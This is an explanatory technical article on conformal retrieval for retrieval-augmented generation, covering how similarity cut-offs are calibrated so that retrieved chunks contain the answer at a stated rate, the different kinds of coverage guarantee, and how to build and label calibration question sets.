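# Conformal retrieval: setting similarity cut-offs so that retrieved text contains the answer at a stated rate

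## How retrieval cut-offs are set and what conformal prediction adds

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program finds relevant text in a document collection and a language model uses that text to answer a question. This lets an organisation use documents that the model never saw in training, and update them when the facts change without changing the model. Every RAG system needs a rule for how much text to pass to the model, usually a round number that a developer picked. Conformal retrieval instead computes the number from questions with known answers, so that the retrieved text contains the answer for a chosen share, such as 90%, of new questions of the same kind.

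### One question, from collection to answer

OpenAI's *Retrieval*, a developer guide to the company's search service, uses the example question "When did we go to the moon?" Before anyone asks it, the system splits the documents into chunks, pieces of text that it stores and retrieves as single units (papers also call them passages or snippets). OpenAI's default chunk is 800 tokens long, a token being a word or part of one. Neighbouring chunks overlap by 400 tokens, which lowers the risk of splitting an answer between them. The cardiology study *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model for Angiographic Prediction of Coronary Physiology* used much smaller chunks, dividing four clinical guidelines and statements into pieces of 500 characters with an overlap of 100.

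An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers (1,536 of them in the cardiology study). Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The same model embeds the question, and the search engine computes the cosine similarity between the question's vector and each chunk's vector, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

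In OpenAI's example, a sentence dating the first lunar landing to July 1969 has a similarity of 0.65 to the question, although the two share no keywords. A sentence naming Neil Armstrong as the first man on the moon scores 0.43, and one about eating a delicious moon cake scores 0.28. The first sentence is the answer chunk, a chunk that contains the answer to the question.

The search engine sorts the chunks by similarity and returns the top K, called the candidate list. A rule then determines how many candidates to keep. The system puts these and the question into a prompt, and the language model answers that it was in July 1969.

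### Where the chain breaks

The answer is hard to miss among three chunks, but among tens of thousands, the chunk containing it may rank below the cut-off and be left out of the prompt. A separate failure occurs when the prompt includes the answer chunk but the model still answers incorrectly.

The most common type of failure varies by system. *Graph Topology Meets Energy-Driven Pathfinding* (2026) attributes 149 of the failures it classifies (74.5%) to searches that returned no document with the needed evidence. In *Analyzing Quality-Latency-Resource Trade-offs in a Technical Documentation RAG Assistant Using LoRA Adaptation* (2026), only 19 of 100 sampled failing answers were retrieval misses, while more than half failed to reproduce an exact value, such as a command or a version number. The systems and tasks differ too much for either figure to serve as a general estimate.

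A miss is especially harmful because the model tends to answer anyway. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sorted questions by whether the retrieved text held enough information to answer them. When it did not, large models of that time (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5) often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. They were right in 35–62% of such cases, but even then a reader who wants an answer grounded in the documents does not have one.

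Better retrieval does little for the second failure, in which the model has the right passage but still answers badly. In *GeopoliticalQA* (2026), a benchmark built on intelligence reports, the best reader model gave flawed answers to 28% of factual questions and 70% of questions about risk, even though it had the correct passages. Small models do far worse. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) tested a model with 7 billion parameters on questions it could not answer alone. When given a passage containing the answer, it produced the exact answer 14.6% of the time. These are small or older models, and current ones very likely do better. Even so, a guarantee about retrieval covers only the first failure.

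### Fixed counts and fixed thresholds

The most common rule is to pass on a fixed number of chunks, usually called top-k. There is no standard number. OpenAI's service returns up to 10 results by default, and Amazon Bedrock, AWS's model service, returns up to 5. The cardiology study used 5, while *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support* used 20.

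A fixed count retrieves the same number of chunks for every question, but the moon question needs one and a comparison of five drugs may need a dozen. *Pre-retrieval Query Clustering for Adaptive Top-k Document Retrieval in RAG Systems* (Xia, 2026) describes how a fixed count adds noise and cost for simple questions and leaves out needed evidence for complex ones.

The alternative is a cut-off, a similarity value above which a chunk goes to the language model, so the number of chunks can vary from question to question. Google Cloud's *RAG Engine API* offers both a count and a similarity threshold. OpenAI offers an optional score threshold and warns that a higher value may exclude useful chunks. It is hard to know what value to choose. For the moon question, a cut-off of 0.5 works but 0.7 returns nothing, although both values seem reasonable.

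*An Approach for Embedding-Guided Function Reuse Detection in Embedded C Software* (2026), which deals with code search, notes that cosine similarities are not comparable across embedding models. A cut-off that works in one system is therefore a poor guide to what will work in another. In *SeekerGym* (2026), a benchmark that uses OpenAI's larger embedding model, even well-written queries frequently returned nothing at a cut-off of 0.70. *GuidedRAG* (2026) treats 0.83 as a sensible cut-off for its own system, yet about a quarter of the corpus still passes it as false positives.

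A high similarity score does not reliably mean that the search has succeeded. *The Magnitude Mirage* (2026) tested how well the top similarity score separates successful retrievals from failed ones on questions that require reasoning. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the top score reached 0.583, while a measure based on the gap between scores reached 0.724 on the same questions.

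Some developers tune the threshold on data. *Evaluation of LLMs in retrieving food and nutritional context for RAG systems* (2026) computed the distances between all vectors in its database, tried three thresholds (the mean distance, and one standard deviation above and below it) and kept the one that retrieved best. This is better than guessing, but the developer still doesn't know how often text containing the answer to a new user's question will pass the threshold.

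Chakraborty, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Context Engineering for RAG*, measured what the usual rules actually keep. They worked with NeuCLIR, a test collection, and counted the share of relevant chunks that each rule retained:

| Rule | Relevant chunks kept | Text removed |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30 chunks | 76% | 30% |
| Top 25 chunks | 68% | 39% |
| Cosine similarity of at least 0.50 | 76% (standard deviation across questions: 20 points) | 35% |
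| Cosine similarity of at least 0.60 | 43% (standard deviation: 15 points) | 69% |

Moving the threshold by 0.1 lowered the rate at which retrieved text contained the answer by 33 percentage points. A developer could not have predicted this drop from the thresholds alone and would need labelled data to measure it. With the same data, the developer could instead choose a rate first and then calculate the threshold.

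### Split conformal prediction in words

Conformal prediction is a statistical technique for producing sets of possible answers that contain the true one at a chosen rate. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) traces the central theorem to Vovk, Gammerman and Saunders. The version relevant here is split conformal prediction, so called because it holds back some labelled data only to set the threshold.

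Suppose a hospital has 200 questions and knows, for each, which chunk contains the answer. These are the calibration set. For every question the hospital computes the similarity between the question and its answer chunk, which gives 200 numbers. It sorts them and looks for the value that about 180 of them reach. Say this is 0.41. From then on the system passes along every chunk with a similarity of 0.41 or more. Had the moon question come up there, the landing and Armstrong chunks would have gone through and the moon cake would not. (The exact position in the sorted list involves a small correction for the size of the calibration set.)

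The error rate, α, is the share of cases in which the hospital accepts a miss, here 10%. Coverage is the share of cases in which the returned set contains the answer, so the target coverage is 1−α. The literature usually uses a nonconformity score, which is higher the worse a chunk matches a question, such as the negative of the cosine similarity. The cut-off is then an upper limit on the score, and the rest of the procedure is unchanged.

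The guarantee assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one stream of questions meet this condition. The new question's answer chunk is then no more likely than those of the calibration questions to fall in the lowest tenth by similarity. This holds even if similarity is a poor measure of relevance, and whatever distribution it follows. Calibrating on doctors' questions and then opening the system to patients would break exchangeability.

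The guarantee is also marginal, meaning that it holds on average over questions and calibration sets, not for each question or topic. For example, if four-fifths of the hospital's questions are easy, and the cut-off keeps the answer chunk for 97% of those but only 62% of the rest, overall coverage is still the promised 90%. That figure could mislead a patient with a hard question.

A bad similarity measure makes the retrieved sets larger but doesn't break the coverage guarantee. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that the guarantee holds even when the score is random noise, because the sets grow until they contain the right answer often enough by chance. In retrieval, that means putting most of the collection in the prompt. Returning every chunk achieves full coverage but isn't useful, so a coverage figure means little without the size of the retrieved set.

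Conformal prediction may produce nearly the same sets as careful tuning. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jenkins and Cardei, 2026) compared conformal thresholds, set without access to the test data, with a fixed threshold tuned on that data. Both gave essentially the same trade-off between coverage and set size. Conformal prediction adds a rate that the developer can state before the system goes live, under an assumption that someone can check.

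### How the method came to retrieval

*Efficient Conformal Prediction via Cascaded Inference with Expanded Admission* (Fisch, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) applied conformal prediction to finding Wikipedia text that could verify a claim, before RAG systems were common. In one of the paper's examples, the articles on Michael Collins, Apollo 11 and the 2019 film about the mission all support the claim that Collins took part in the Apollo mission to the moon. Requiring one particular article would be needlessly strict, so the returned set only has to contain at least one acceptable piece of evidence.

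In July 2023, *TRAQ* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2023) brought conformal prediction to RAG. The method calibrates a retriever so that its set of passages contains the relevant one at a chosen rate. To cover RAG end to end, it also produces a set of generated answers with its own guarantee.

Rouzrokh, Faghani and colleagues (2024), in *CONFLARE*, made the retrieval cut-off the whole method. The group, based mainly at the Mayo Clinic, wrote in April 2024 that it knew of no earlier report applying conformal prediction to the retrieval phase of RAG. *TRAQ* had in fact done so nine months before, though with a different aim. *CONFLARE* is much the simpler of the two, and has four steps:

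1. Collect questions that the stored documents can answer, either from people who resemble the future users or from a language model that writes them from sampled documents.
2. For each question, go down the chunks in order of similarity until one contains the answer, and record its similarity.
3. Choose an error rate and find the similarity value that leaves that share of the recorded values below it.
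4. For each new question, pass every chunk above that value to the language model.

A language model can also do the checking in step 2, which removes the need for human labour, although Rouzrokh and colleagues warn that not every model can judge whether a chunk answers a specialised question. They also describe three other weaknesses. The guarantee does not hold if the calibration questions do not resemble the real ones. Setting a very low error rate, or using an embedding model that separates topics badly, can let through more text than the language model can take in. The model may also misuse the retrieved text, for instance by basing its answer on only one of two documents that contradict each other.

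The group also released a Python package, *CONFLARE*. The sample run on its PyPI page builds 100 calibration records on deep learning and sets the error rate to 10%. The resulting cosine distance threshold is 0.456, which is a similarity of 0.544 if distance means one minus similarity. For a question about how a transformer model could help detect COVID, the software retrieves two documents.

That example shows the software at work but is not evidence about coverage. The paper reports no experiment that set a rate, ran the procedure on fresh questions and counted how often it retrieved the answer chunk. This is a large omission, because the method's whole appeal is that it retrieves the answer at a stated rate.

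Other groups have since measured coverage for related procedures. Chakraborty and colleagues calibrated on some topics from two test collections, NeuCLIR and RAGTIME, and tested on others. Coverage met or slightly exceeded its target at every error rate from 5% to 40%. Their guarantee is for the share of relevant chunks kept, which differs slightly from the guarantee in *CONFLARE*. *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (2026) instead uses the calibrated threshold to mark individual chunks as trusted or not.

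Jenkins and Cardei calibrated separate sets of passages that support and refute a claim. On VitaminC, a fact-checking benchmark, measured coverage stayed within 3.0 percentage points of the target for supporting evidence and within 5.4 points for refuting evidence, and the deviations were above the target. On FEVER, another fact-checking benchmark, coverage fell up to 12.7 points below the target. Their guarantee applies only when the evidence is already in the candidate list, since a threshold cannot recover a passage that the search did not return.

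## Deciding what the guarantee should promise

A question can have more than one relevant chunk. A hospital's documents might give the maximum dose of a drug in a guideline, a formulary and a patient leaflet. "The retrieved text contains the answer" could then mean that at least one of the three passes the cut-off, or most of them, or all of them. Each reading leads to a different cut-off from the same calibration data, so the developer has to choose a reading before setting the cut-off.

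### Three kinds of coverage

Let R(q) be the set of chunks relevant to a question q, and S(q) the set of chunks that pass the cut-off. The error rate is α, as before.

| Coverage | Guarantee | Similarities that go into the calibration list |
|---|---|---|
| At-least-one | P(S(q) ∩ R(q) ≠ ∅) ≥ 1 − α | The best-scoring relevant chunk of each question |
| Per-chunk | P(c ∈ S(q), given c ∈ R(q)) ≥ 1 − α | Every relevant chunk, pooled over questions |
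| All-evidence | P(R(q) ⊆ S(q)) ≥ 1 − α | The worst-scoring relevant chunk of each question |

At-least-one coverage is the share of questions for which the retrieved set contains one or more answer chunks. Per-chunk coverage is the share of all relevant chunks, pooled across questions, that pass the cut-off. All-evidence coverage is the share of questions for which every relevant chunk passes.

Only the calibration list differs. Suppose a calibration question has three relevant chunks, with similarities of 0.71, 0.55 and 0.38. For at-least-one coverage the developer records 0.71, because if any of the three passes, the best one does. For all-evidence coverage the developer records 0.38, because if the worst one passes, they all do. For per-chunk coverage all three values go into the list. The rest of the procedure is unchanged. (With nonconformity scores, the best chunk has the minimum score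 and the worst has the maximum.)

*CONFLARE* targets at-least-one coverage, since it records only the first answer chunk in the ranking. Chakraborty and colleagues use per-chunk coverage. Jenkins and Cardei use at-least-one coverage and offer all-evidence coverage as a variant. The three kinds of coverage are the same if every question has exactly one relevant chunk.

They can differ a lot otherwise. Take ten test questions, nine with one relevant chunk each and one with eleven, which makes 20 relevant chunks. A cut-off that misses two of them has 90% per-chunk coverage whichever two they are, but the other figures depend on where the misses fall:

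| The two missed chunks | Per-chunk | At-least-one | All-evidence | Average share missed per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the question with eleven | 90% | 100% | 90% | 1.8% |
| One from that question, one from another | 90% | 90% | 80% | 10.9% |
| Both from questions with one chunk | 90% | 80% | 80% | 20% |

In the last row, two of the ten people asking get no answer chunk, so 90% per-chunk coverage does not guarantee that nine people in ten will get one.

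### Bounding the average share missed

The last column of that table can itself be the target. Angelopoulos and Bates describe conformal risk control, an extension of conformal prediction that puts a limit on the average of a loss instead of on the rate of misses. For retrieval the natural loss is the share of a question's relevant chunks that fail the cut-off:

ℓ(q) = 1 − |S(q) ∩ R(q)| / |R(q)|

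The guarantee is that the expected loss on a new question is at most α. The developer starts with a cut-off that lets everything through and raises it as long as the losses on the n calibration questions total no more than (n + 1)α − 1. With 199 questions and α at 10%, the limit is 19, or an average loss of about 9.5%. Subtracting 1 allows for the new question, which could have the worst possible loss.

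The method works for any bounded loss that never increases as the retrieved set grows. At-least-one coverage is the case where the loss is 1 if every relevant chunk is missed and 0 otherwise. All-evidence coverage is the case where the loss is 1 if any relevant chunk is missed and 0 otherwise. The share of relevant chunks missed always lies between these two losses, so at the same α and with the same calibration questions, its cut-off lies between their cut-offs or equals one of them.

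The pooled per-chunk cut-off has no fixed position relative to the other cut-offs. If one question in twenty has twenty relevant chunks and the rest have one each, that question's chunks make up about half the pool. If those chunks all have low similarity, the pooled cut-off can be lower than the one for all-evidence coverage.

An average loss does not show how the misses are distributed across questions. A 10% average loss could mean that every question loses a tenth of its evidence, which would be tolerable when summarizing forty documents, or that one question in ten loses all of its evidence.

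Xu, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Two-stage Risk Control with Application to Ranked Retrieval*, extend risk control to search engines where a fast model fetches candidates and a slower, better one scores them. Each step has its own cut-off and limit on the loss, and a document has to pass both cut-offs. The loss in the first step is the share of relevant documents missed. The loss in the second step is a variant of nDCG, a standard measure of ranking quality, which gives more weight to the most relevant documents. Missing the document that should rank first adds twice as much to this loss as missing the one that should rank third.

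The limit on the first step holds for a calibration set of any size. The limit on the second step is proven for a finite calibration set only if the developer splits the data and knows in advance a first cut-off loose enough to make the second target reachable. Otherwise, the proof requires the calibration set to grow without bound. In experiments on two web-search datasets, MSLR-Web and Yahoo LTRC, the version without the split came close to its targets. With the second limit set at 20%, the measured loss was slightly above it, at 20.06% on MSLR-Web and 20.14% on Yahoo.

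The first limit mattered little for this version. With both limits at 10% on MSLR-Web, the first step missed only 0.7% of relevant documents, and tightening the first limit to 1% left the final set at about 68 documents per query. A document lost in the first step cannot return in the second, so a strict second limit already requires a loose first cut-off. The weighting also worked as intended, and the final set held 95% of the more relevant documents and 86% of those with the lowest relevant grade. These experiments tested ranking without a language model, and 68 documents is far more than most RAG systems pass on. The method would still carry over to the many RAG systems that also search in two steps.

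### Several chunks from one question

Pooling also creates a problem for the proof. Split conformal prediction needs the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, but chunks from the same question tend to resemble each other. A clumsily worded question lowers the similarity of all its relevant chunks at once. Overlap between chunks increases the resemblance. Chakraborty and colleagues, for example, cut documents into 500-character windows that overlap by 100 characters in total. A thousand relevant chunks from fifty questions therefore carry much less information than a thousand from a thousand questions.

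Chakraborty and colleagues calibrate and test on different topics, so no topic has chunks in both sets. This does not make the pooled chunks exchangeable with a chunk from a new topic, so the usual proof of coverage doesn't apply. Their measured coverage still met its targets, so the problem need not be large in practice.

Lee, Barber and Willett (2023) study the same problem outside retrieval in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*. Their example is a study that samples classrooms and then several children in each. Children in one class are more alike than children from different classes, so ordinary exchangeability fails. A weaker condition still holds, because the classes are exchangeable with each other and so are the children within each class. In retrieval, each question corresponds to a class and its relevant chunks correspond to the children.

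They fix this by giving every group the same total weight. With n calibration questions, each question gets a weight of 1/(n + 1), which its relevant chunks share equally. The remaining 1/(n + 1) goes to an imaginary chunk that never passes, to allow for the new question. The cut-off is the highest similarity at which the chunks that pass have a combined weight of at least 1 − α. A relevant chunk drawn at random from a new question then passes with probability at least 1 − α. If no scores are tied, the probability is also at most 1 − α + 2/(n + 1).

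Suppose the ten questions from the table above were the calibration set. Each question has a weight of 1/11, split equally among its chunks, so all the chunks together weigh 10/11, or 90.9%. With a target of 90%, the chunks that fail can have a combined weight of at most 0.9 percentage points. If a question has only one chunk, that chunk weighs 9.1 points and has to pass. The question with eleven chunks has about 0.8 points on each, so one of them may fail. Ordinary pooling would also allow one of the 20 chunks to fail, but that chunk could belong to any question.

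This weighting gives the same cut-off as conformal risk control. The combined weight of the passing chunks is the sum of 1 − ℓ(q) over the calibration questions, divided by n + 1. Requiring this to be at least 1 − α and rearranging gives

sum of ℓ(q) ≤ (n + 1)α − 1,

which is the rule from the previous section. A developer who wants a per-chunk guarantee with a sound proof can therefore use conformal risk control with the missed-share loss. The meaning of the guarantee changes slightly, because every question now counts equally, whereas in a pool a question with eleven relevant chunks counts eleven times.

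A simpler option, which Lee and colleagues credit to Dunn and colleagues, is to draw one relevant chunk at random from each question and run ordinary split conformal prediction on those chunks. This is valid but discards most of the labels. In a simulation with a target of 80% and only ten calibration groups, the weighted method covered 85.5% of new cases and the single draw covered 81.8%. With 50 groups, coverage was 81.3% and 80.5%. The single draw is closer to the target on average, but its result depends more on which data the developer collected. Lee and colleagues also tested equal weights without the allowance for the new group, and with ten groups coverage fell to 76.6%, below the target.

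The weighted method overshoots its target when there are few groups. Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction*, show that it in effect calibrates at a level (1 − α)/n above the target. With a 90% target and 20 calibration questions, that level is 94.5%, so the retrieved sets are larger than they need to be. With 200 questions, the excess is less than half a percentage point.

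Mallick and colleagues also extend the method to groups that already have a few observations. In retrieval, this could be a question for which the user has already marked some chunks as relevant. Their proof assumes that a group's size is unrelated to its contents. This is doubtful for retrieval, since a broad question may have many relevant chunks and also lower similarities.

At-least-one and all-evidence coverage avoid the whole difficulty, because each question contributes only one number to the calibration list.

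### What it costs to keep all the evidence

All-evidence coverage can make the retrieved sets much larger. Jenkins and Cardei measured this increase with Conformal Evidence Sets, their method of building separate support and refutation sets.

They tested it mainly on VitaminC, which pairs claims with passages from different revisions of the same Wikipedia paragraph. One claim states that fewer than 40,626 coronavirus cases had been confirmed by 10 February 2020. One revision of the paragraph gives 40,625 cases and another gives 40,627. With α at 10%, the first revision goes into the support set and the second into the refutation set. A method that looked only for support would leave out the second revision.

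A language model trained to judge whether one text follows from another gives each passage two scores, the probability that it supports the claim and the probability that it contradicts the claim. Each score has its own cut-off because the two are distributed differently. Jenkins and Cardei calibrated the cut-offs on 2,000 claims and tested them on 2,000 others. The list for each claim held its labelled passages and six unrelated ones from other claims, so the test left out the search step, though a small live pilot included it.

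The error rates of the two sides add up, so if each has a 90% guarantee, the guarantee that both sets contain valid evidence is only 80%. On the 1,196 test claims with both kinds of evidence, the measured rate was 84.3%. To guarantee 90% for both together, each side needs an error rate of 5%, which gave a measured rate of 92.1%.

The comparison of at-least-one and all-evidence coverage is for the support sets, with α at 10%:

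| Calibrated for | At-least-one coverage | All-evidence coverage | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| At-least-one | 92.1% | 45.7% | 3.26 passages |
| All-evidence | 99.5% | 91.6% | 8.31 passages |

Each version met its own target. But the first dropped some of the supporting evidence for more than half of the claims, and keeping all of it took 2.5 times as many passages. Someone who saw only the 92% figure could easily assume the sets were nearly complete.

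How much the stricter guarantee enlarges the retrieved set depends on how many relevant passages a typical case has. On FEVER, where fewer claims have several pieces of evidence, the average set grew only from 0.64 to 1.14 passages, though coverage was below target for both guarantees. A developer with complete labels can compute both cut-offs and compare the set sizes before choosing.

### Which guarantee suits which task

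At-least-one coverage is usually enough for looking up a single fact. If three documents give the same maximum dose, the language model needs only one of them. Jenkins and Cardei recommend this version for triage, where a human reviewer wants one good passage to start from. At-least-one coverage is a poor choice when documents disagree. If the hospital has updated its guideline but not its leaflet, and the labels mark both as answer chunks, retrieving only the outdated leaflet satisfies the guarantee.

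Multi-step questions need several chunks. "How old was the first man on the moon when he landed?" needs one chunk with the date of the landing and another with Neil Armstrong's date of birth, and either is useless without the other. At-least-one coverage of 90% is almost no help in estimating how often such a question can be answered. All-evidence coverage is the right guarantee here, but it can require retrieving much more text. The chunk about Armstrong's birth may not mention the moon, so its similarity to the question is likely to be low. If more than a tenth of the calibration questions have a chunk like this, a 90% guarantee requires a lower cut-off for every question.

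All-evidence coverage is also too strict when the documents repeat themselves. If five chunks give the date of the landing, it requires all five. The developer can instead label complete sets of evidence, each sufficient to answer the question, then score each set by its worst chunk and record the score of the best set. The usual proof then guarantees, at the stated rate, that at least one complete set passes. This takes more careful labelling. Jenkins and Cardei don't use this approach. Their method scores each passage separately and does not model evidence that suffices only in combination.

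Jenkins and Cardei recommend all-evidence coverage for audits and for displaying citations. It suits audits because an auditor checking whether a company disclosed a risk needs any passage that contradicts the others, and that passage may well have the lowest similarity. A 90% guarantee still allows incomplete evidence for up to one question in ten, so an audit would probably need a lower error rate, which means larger sets.

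A guarantee on the average share of relevant chunks missed suits broad questions with many relevant chunks, such as a request to summarise what a collection contains on a topic. Missing two chunks out of forty matters little for such a question, and requiring all forty could let in most of the collection.

### How many of the kept chunks are relevant

All of these guarantees concern recall, which is the share of relevant chunks that the system keeps. They are easy to misread as guarantees of precision, the share of kept chunks that are relevant, but a system can have high recall and very low precision.

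Suppose a candidate list has 100 chunks, of which 4 are relevant, and a cut-off that keeps 90% of relevant chunks also keeps 30% of the others. On average, it keeps 3.6 relevant chunks and 28.8 irrelevant ones, so about 11% of what reaches the language model is relevant, even though the 90% guarantee holds. If 40 of the 100 chunks were relevant and the two rates stayed the same, about 67% would be relevant. Precision therefore depends on how common relevant chunks are, which calibrating for coverage does not account for.

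The mistake also appears in the research literature. *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* computes its cut-off from the scores of correct chunks, in the usual way. If s is a chunk's retrieval score and t the cut-off, this supports the statement

P(s ≥ t, given that the chunk is correct) ≥ 1 − α.

Equation 3 of the paper has the two parts the other way round:

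P(the chunk is correct, given s ≥ t) ≥ 1 − α.

According to the next sentence, the equation guarantees that "a chunk scored above the conformality is from the right source". In the example above, the probability that such a chunk is from the right source would be 11%, not 90%.

The sentence that introduces the equation and a later passage on the results both describe the guarantee correctly, as including the true chunks with a probability of about 1 − α. The slip doesn't affect the calculation of the cut-off, but it matters because the paper calls chunks above the cut-off "trusted", and a user who sees that label next to a passage will probably take it as a claim about that particular passage.

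On VitaminC, Jenkins and Cardei found that lowering the coverage target raised the average share of passages in the support set that supported the claim. This share was 33% at a 95% target, 44.5% at 90% and 57% at 80%. Returning only the best passage, and nothing if its score was below 0.5, gave a precision of 95%, but retrieved supporting evidence for only 64.5% of the claims that had any.

A guarantee on precision is harder to obtain. Lowering the cut-off never reduces recall, but it can raise or lower precision. If the top three chunks are relevant, irrelevant and relevant, precision is 100% after the first, 50% after the second and 67% after the third. Standard conformal risk control does not allow a loss that both rises and falls as the cut-off is lowered. Xu and colleagues suggest replacing the loss at each cut-off with the worst loss at any looser one. This helps little with precision,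 because the loosest cut-off keeps all 100 chunks in the example, 96 of them irrelevant.

*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026), which mentions precision in information retrieval as a use, proves that control is still possible when the developer chooses from a limited grid of cut-offs and the calibration set is large relative to that grid. Controlling precision would also take more labels, because someone has to check the other chunks that pass the cut-off, while calibrating for coverage requires knowing only which chunks are relevant to each question.

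## Building and labelling the calibration set

Once a developer has chosen a kind of coverage, there are four steps before computing the cut-off:

1. Collect questions like those that users will ask.
2. Find the answer chunk or chunks for each question.
3. Record the similarities that the chosen kind of coverage requires.
4. Keep these questions apart from any data that helps tune the retriever.

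The fourth step needs planning first, because a developer who has tuned on a question can no longer use it for calibration. Most of the risk is in the first two steps, since the calculation works on any list of numbers, and poor questions or wrong labels still produce a cut-off that looks normal.

### Stopping at the first answer

For each calibration question, Rouzrokh and colleagues rank the stored chunks by similarity and read down the list until they reach one that could answer the question. They record that chunk's similarity, even if the question came from a different chunk. Suppose a language model wrote a question about a drug's maximum dose from the patient leaflet, and the leaflet has a similarity of 0.52 to the question. If a guideline that also gives the dose has a similarity of 0.61, they record 0.61.

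This is the right number for at-least-one coverage, which depends on the best-scoring answer chunk. A quicker method is to skip the reading and record the source chunk's similarity, 0.52. As long as the source chunk does answer the question, its similarity can't exceed that of the best answer chunk, so this method preserves coverage but lets through more text than necessary. For per-chunk or all-evidence coverage, the labeller has to keep reading after the first answer, because other relevant chunks may rank lower.

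A labeller who makes mistakes may stop too early, because any chunk ranked above the real answer could be wrongly accepted. If the labeller wrongly accepts 5% of chunks that don't answer the question, and the errors are independent, the chance of stopping early is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%, when the real answer ranks fifth, and 37% when it ranks tenth. The questions most likely to be mislabelled are therefore those with low-ranking answers, which should pull the cut-off down.

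### Where the questions come from

The best calibration questions come from logs of real use, but a new system has no logs. The next best come from people who resemble the future users. For a system that answers patients' questions about their medications, Rouzrokh and colleagues suggest several hundred questions on timing, dosage and complications, in the non-technical language a patient would use. Collecting these questions takes time and money, especially if the system covers several fields. A cheaper alternative is to sample stored documents and have a language model write a question and answer from each.

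Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, measured how much this choice matters for a university chatbot in Warsaw. They used Google's Gemini Notebook to generate questions from the faculty's web pages and documents, and asked students what they had recently needed to know.

| | Generated questions | Students' questions |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,851 | 322 |
| Average length | 15.7 words | 6.8 words |
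| Share answered by the three most-used sources | 15.1% | 44.4% |
| Share with no single source that answers them | 0% | 49% |
| Share with the right source in the top five results | 82–90% | 53–55% |

The third and fifth rows leave out the students' questions that had no single source. One generated question asked, in a full formal sentence, about the administrative requirements for next-semester registration. The students' own questions were more like "Session end date?"

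The last row is the at-least-one coverage of a top-5 rule, counted in whole pages and documents. A developer who tested that rule on generated questions would expect it to succeed at least 82% of the time, but it would succeed only a little over half the time on the students' questions. Generating more questions would not have exposed this gap. When Kucia and Gawlik drew 1,000 random samples of 165 generated questions, the best-scoring retriever never fell below 82%. The gap is too large to ignore, even though the students' questions may be unusually short because people put less effort into a survey than into a question they need answered.

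### Why generated questions can set the cut-off too high

A model that writes a question from a chunk tends to reuse the chunk's words. If a leaflet warns that "concomitant administration with grapefruit juice may increase plasma concentrations", the model may write "How does grapefruit juice affect plasma concentrations?", whereas a patient would type "grapefruit ok?" The model's question is likely to have a higher similarity to the chunk. A cut-off set from such questions is therefore high, and the similarity of the patient's question falls below it.

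In *FormBench* (2026), a benchmark built on patents, 69% of the vocabulary of generated questions also appeared in the source passage, with rarer words given more weight. GPT-4o rewrote the questions until this share was 26%, and the score of BM25, which ranks text by exact word matches, fell by 77%. Neural retrievers lost less. Some of the drop may have come from questions losing information in the rewriting, but nobody has checked this. Similarly, adding BM25 to Kucia and Gawlik's vector search raised the top-five rate on generated questions from 85% to 90%, but did not raise it on the students' questions.

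These studies measured rankings, not the effect on a calibrated cut-off. If generated questions score 0.1 higher than real ones, the loss could be of the same order as the 33-point drop on NeuCLIR when the cut-off rose by 0.1.

Generated queries can also be harder to match than real ones. *The Coverage Illusion* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) compared the two in the Danish national encyclopedia, where users often type just the name of a topic, such as the Danish for "human anatomy". A search combining keywords and vectors returned documents for 72% of real queries but about 60% of generated keyword queries, which used a broader vocabulary than the articles. These figures count searches that returned anything, whether or not it answered the query. Calibrating on generated queries in such a system might set the cut-off too low and let through too much text.

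Better prompting helps only partly. Hussain and Nielbo gave GPT-5.2 real queries as examples of style, but the queries it generated averaged 21.5 words, against 7.0 for real ones. After a second model shortened them to an average of 6.5 words, their vocabulary still differed from that of real queries. *OBLIQ-IR* (2026) told the generator to avoid names and rare words from the source document, then compared the generated questions' overlap with their sources to that of the benchmark's own queries. The overlap was similar on three of four tasks, but on the fourth the generated questions shared considerably more common vocabulary with their sources.

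A more direct check is to label a few real questions and count how many have an answer chunk above the cut-off computed from generated questions. Kucia and Gawlik recommend collecting 50 to 100 real questions before launch anyway, and that many is enough to reveal a gap as large as theirs.

### Getting the mix of topics right

Questions can have realistic wording and still cover the wrong topics. In *Coverage, Not Averages*, Klearman, Revutchi and colleagues (2026) studied topic coverage in existing benchmarks, but did not compare generated questions with real ones. They grouped the documents of NFCorpus, a medical benchmark, into 326 topics. Twenty-six of them had 17.3% of the documents but only 1.1% of the queries. The topic of immune cells had 122 documents and one query.

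Their formula for the resulting bias carries over to calibration. Let cₖ be the coverage on topic k at a given cut-off, ŵₖ the topic's share of the calibration questions and wₖ its share of real questions. Then

coverage on the calibration mix − coverage on real questions = Σ (ŵₖ − wₖ) cₖ.

In the earlier hospital example, coverage was 97% on easy questions and 62% on hard ones. If half of the real questions are hard, instead of a fifth, overall coverage falls from 90% to 79.5%.

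Klearman and colleagues generate extra questions for neglected topics, which raised the share of NFCorpus topics with at least one query from 51% to 90%. This helps find weak spots, but calibration questions should follow user demand rather than cover the collection evenly. In Warsaw, the academic calendar alone answered a quarter of the students' questions that had a source. A developer who generates calibration questions should therefore sample documents in proportion to how often users are likely to need them.

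### Who labels the chunks

Human labelling is slow. In *NormasTCU* (Fernandes, Castro and colleagues, 2026), four auditors at Brazil's federal audit court each graded the same 20 documents per query, which took about a month. The public version of the dataset has only 46 queries. Work on conformal retrieval has therefore relied on language models for labels.

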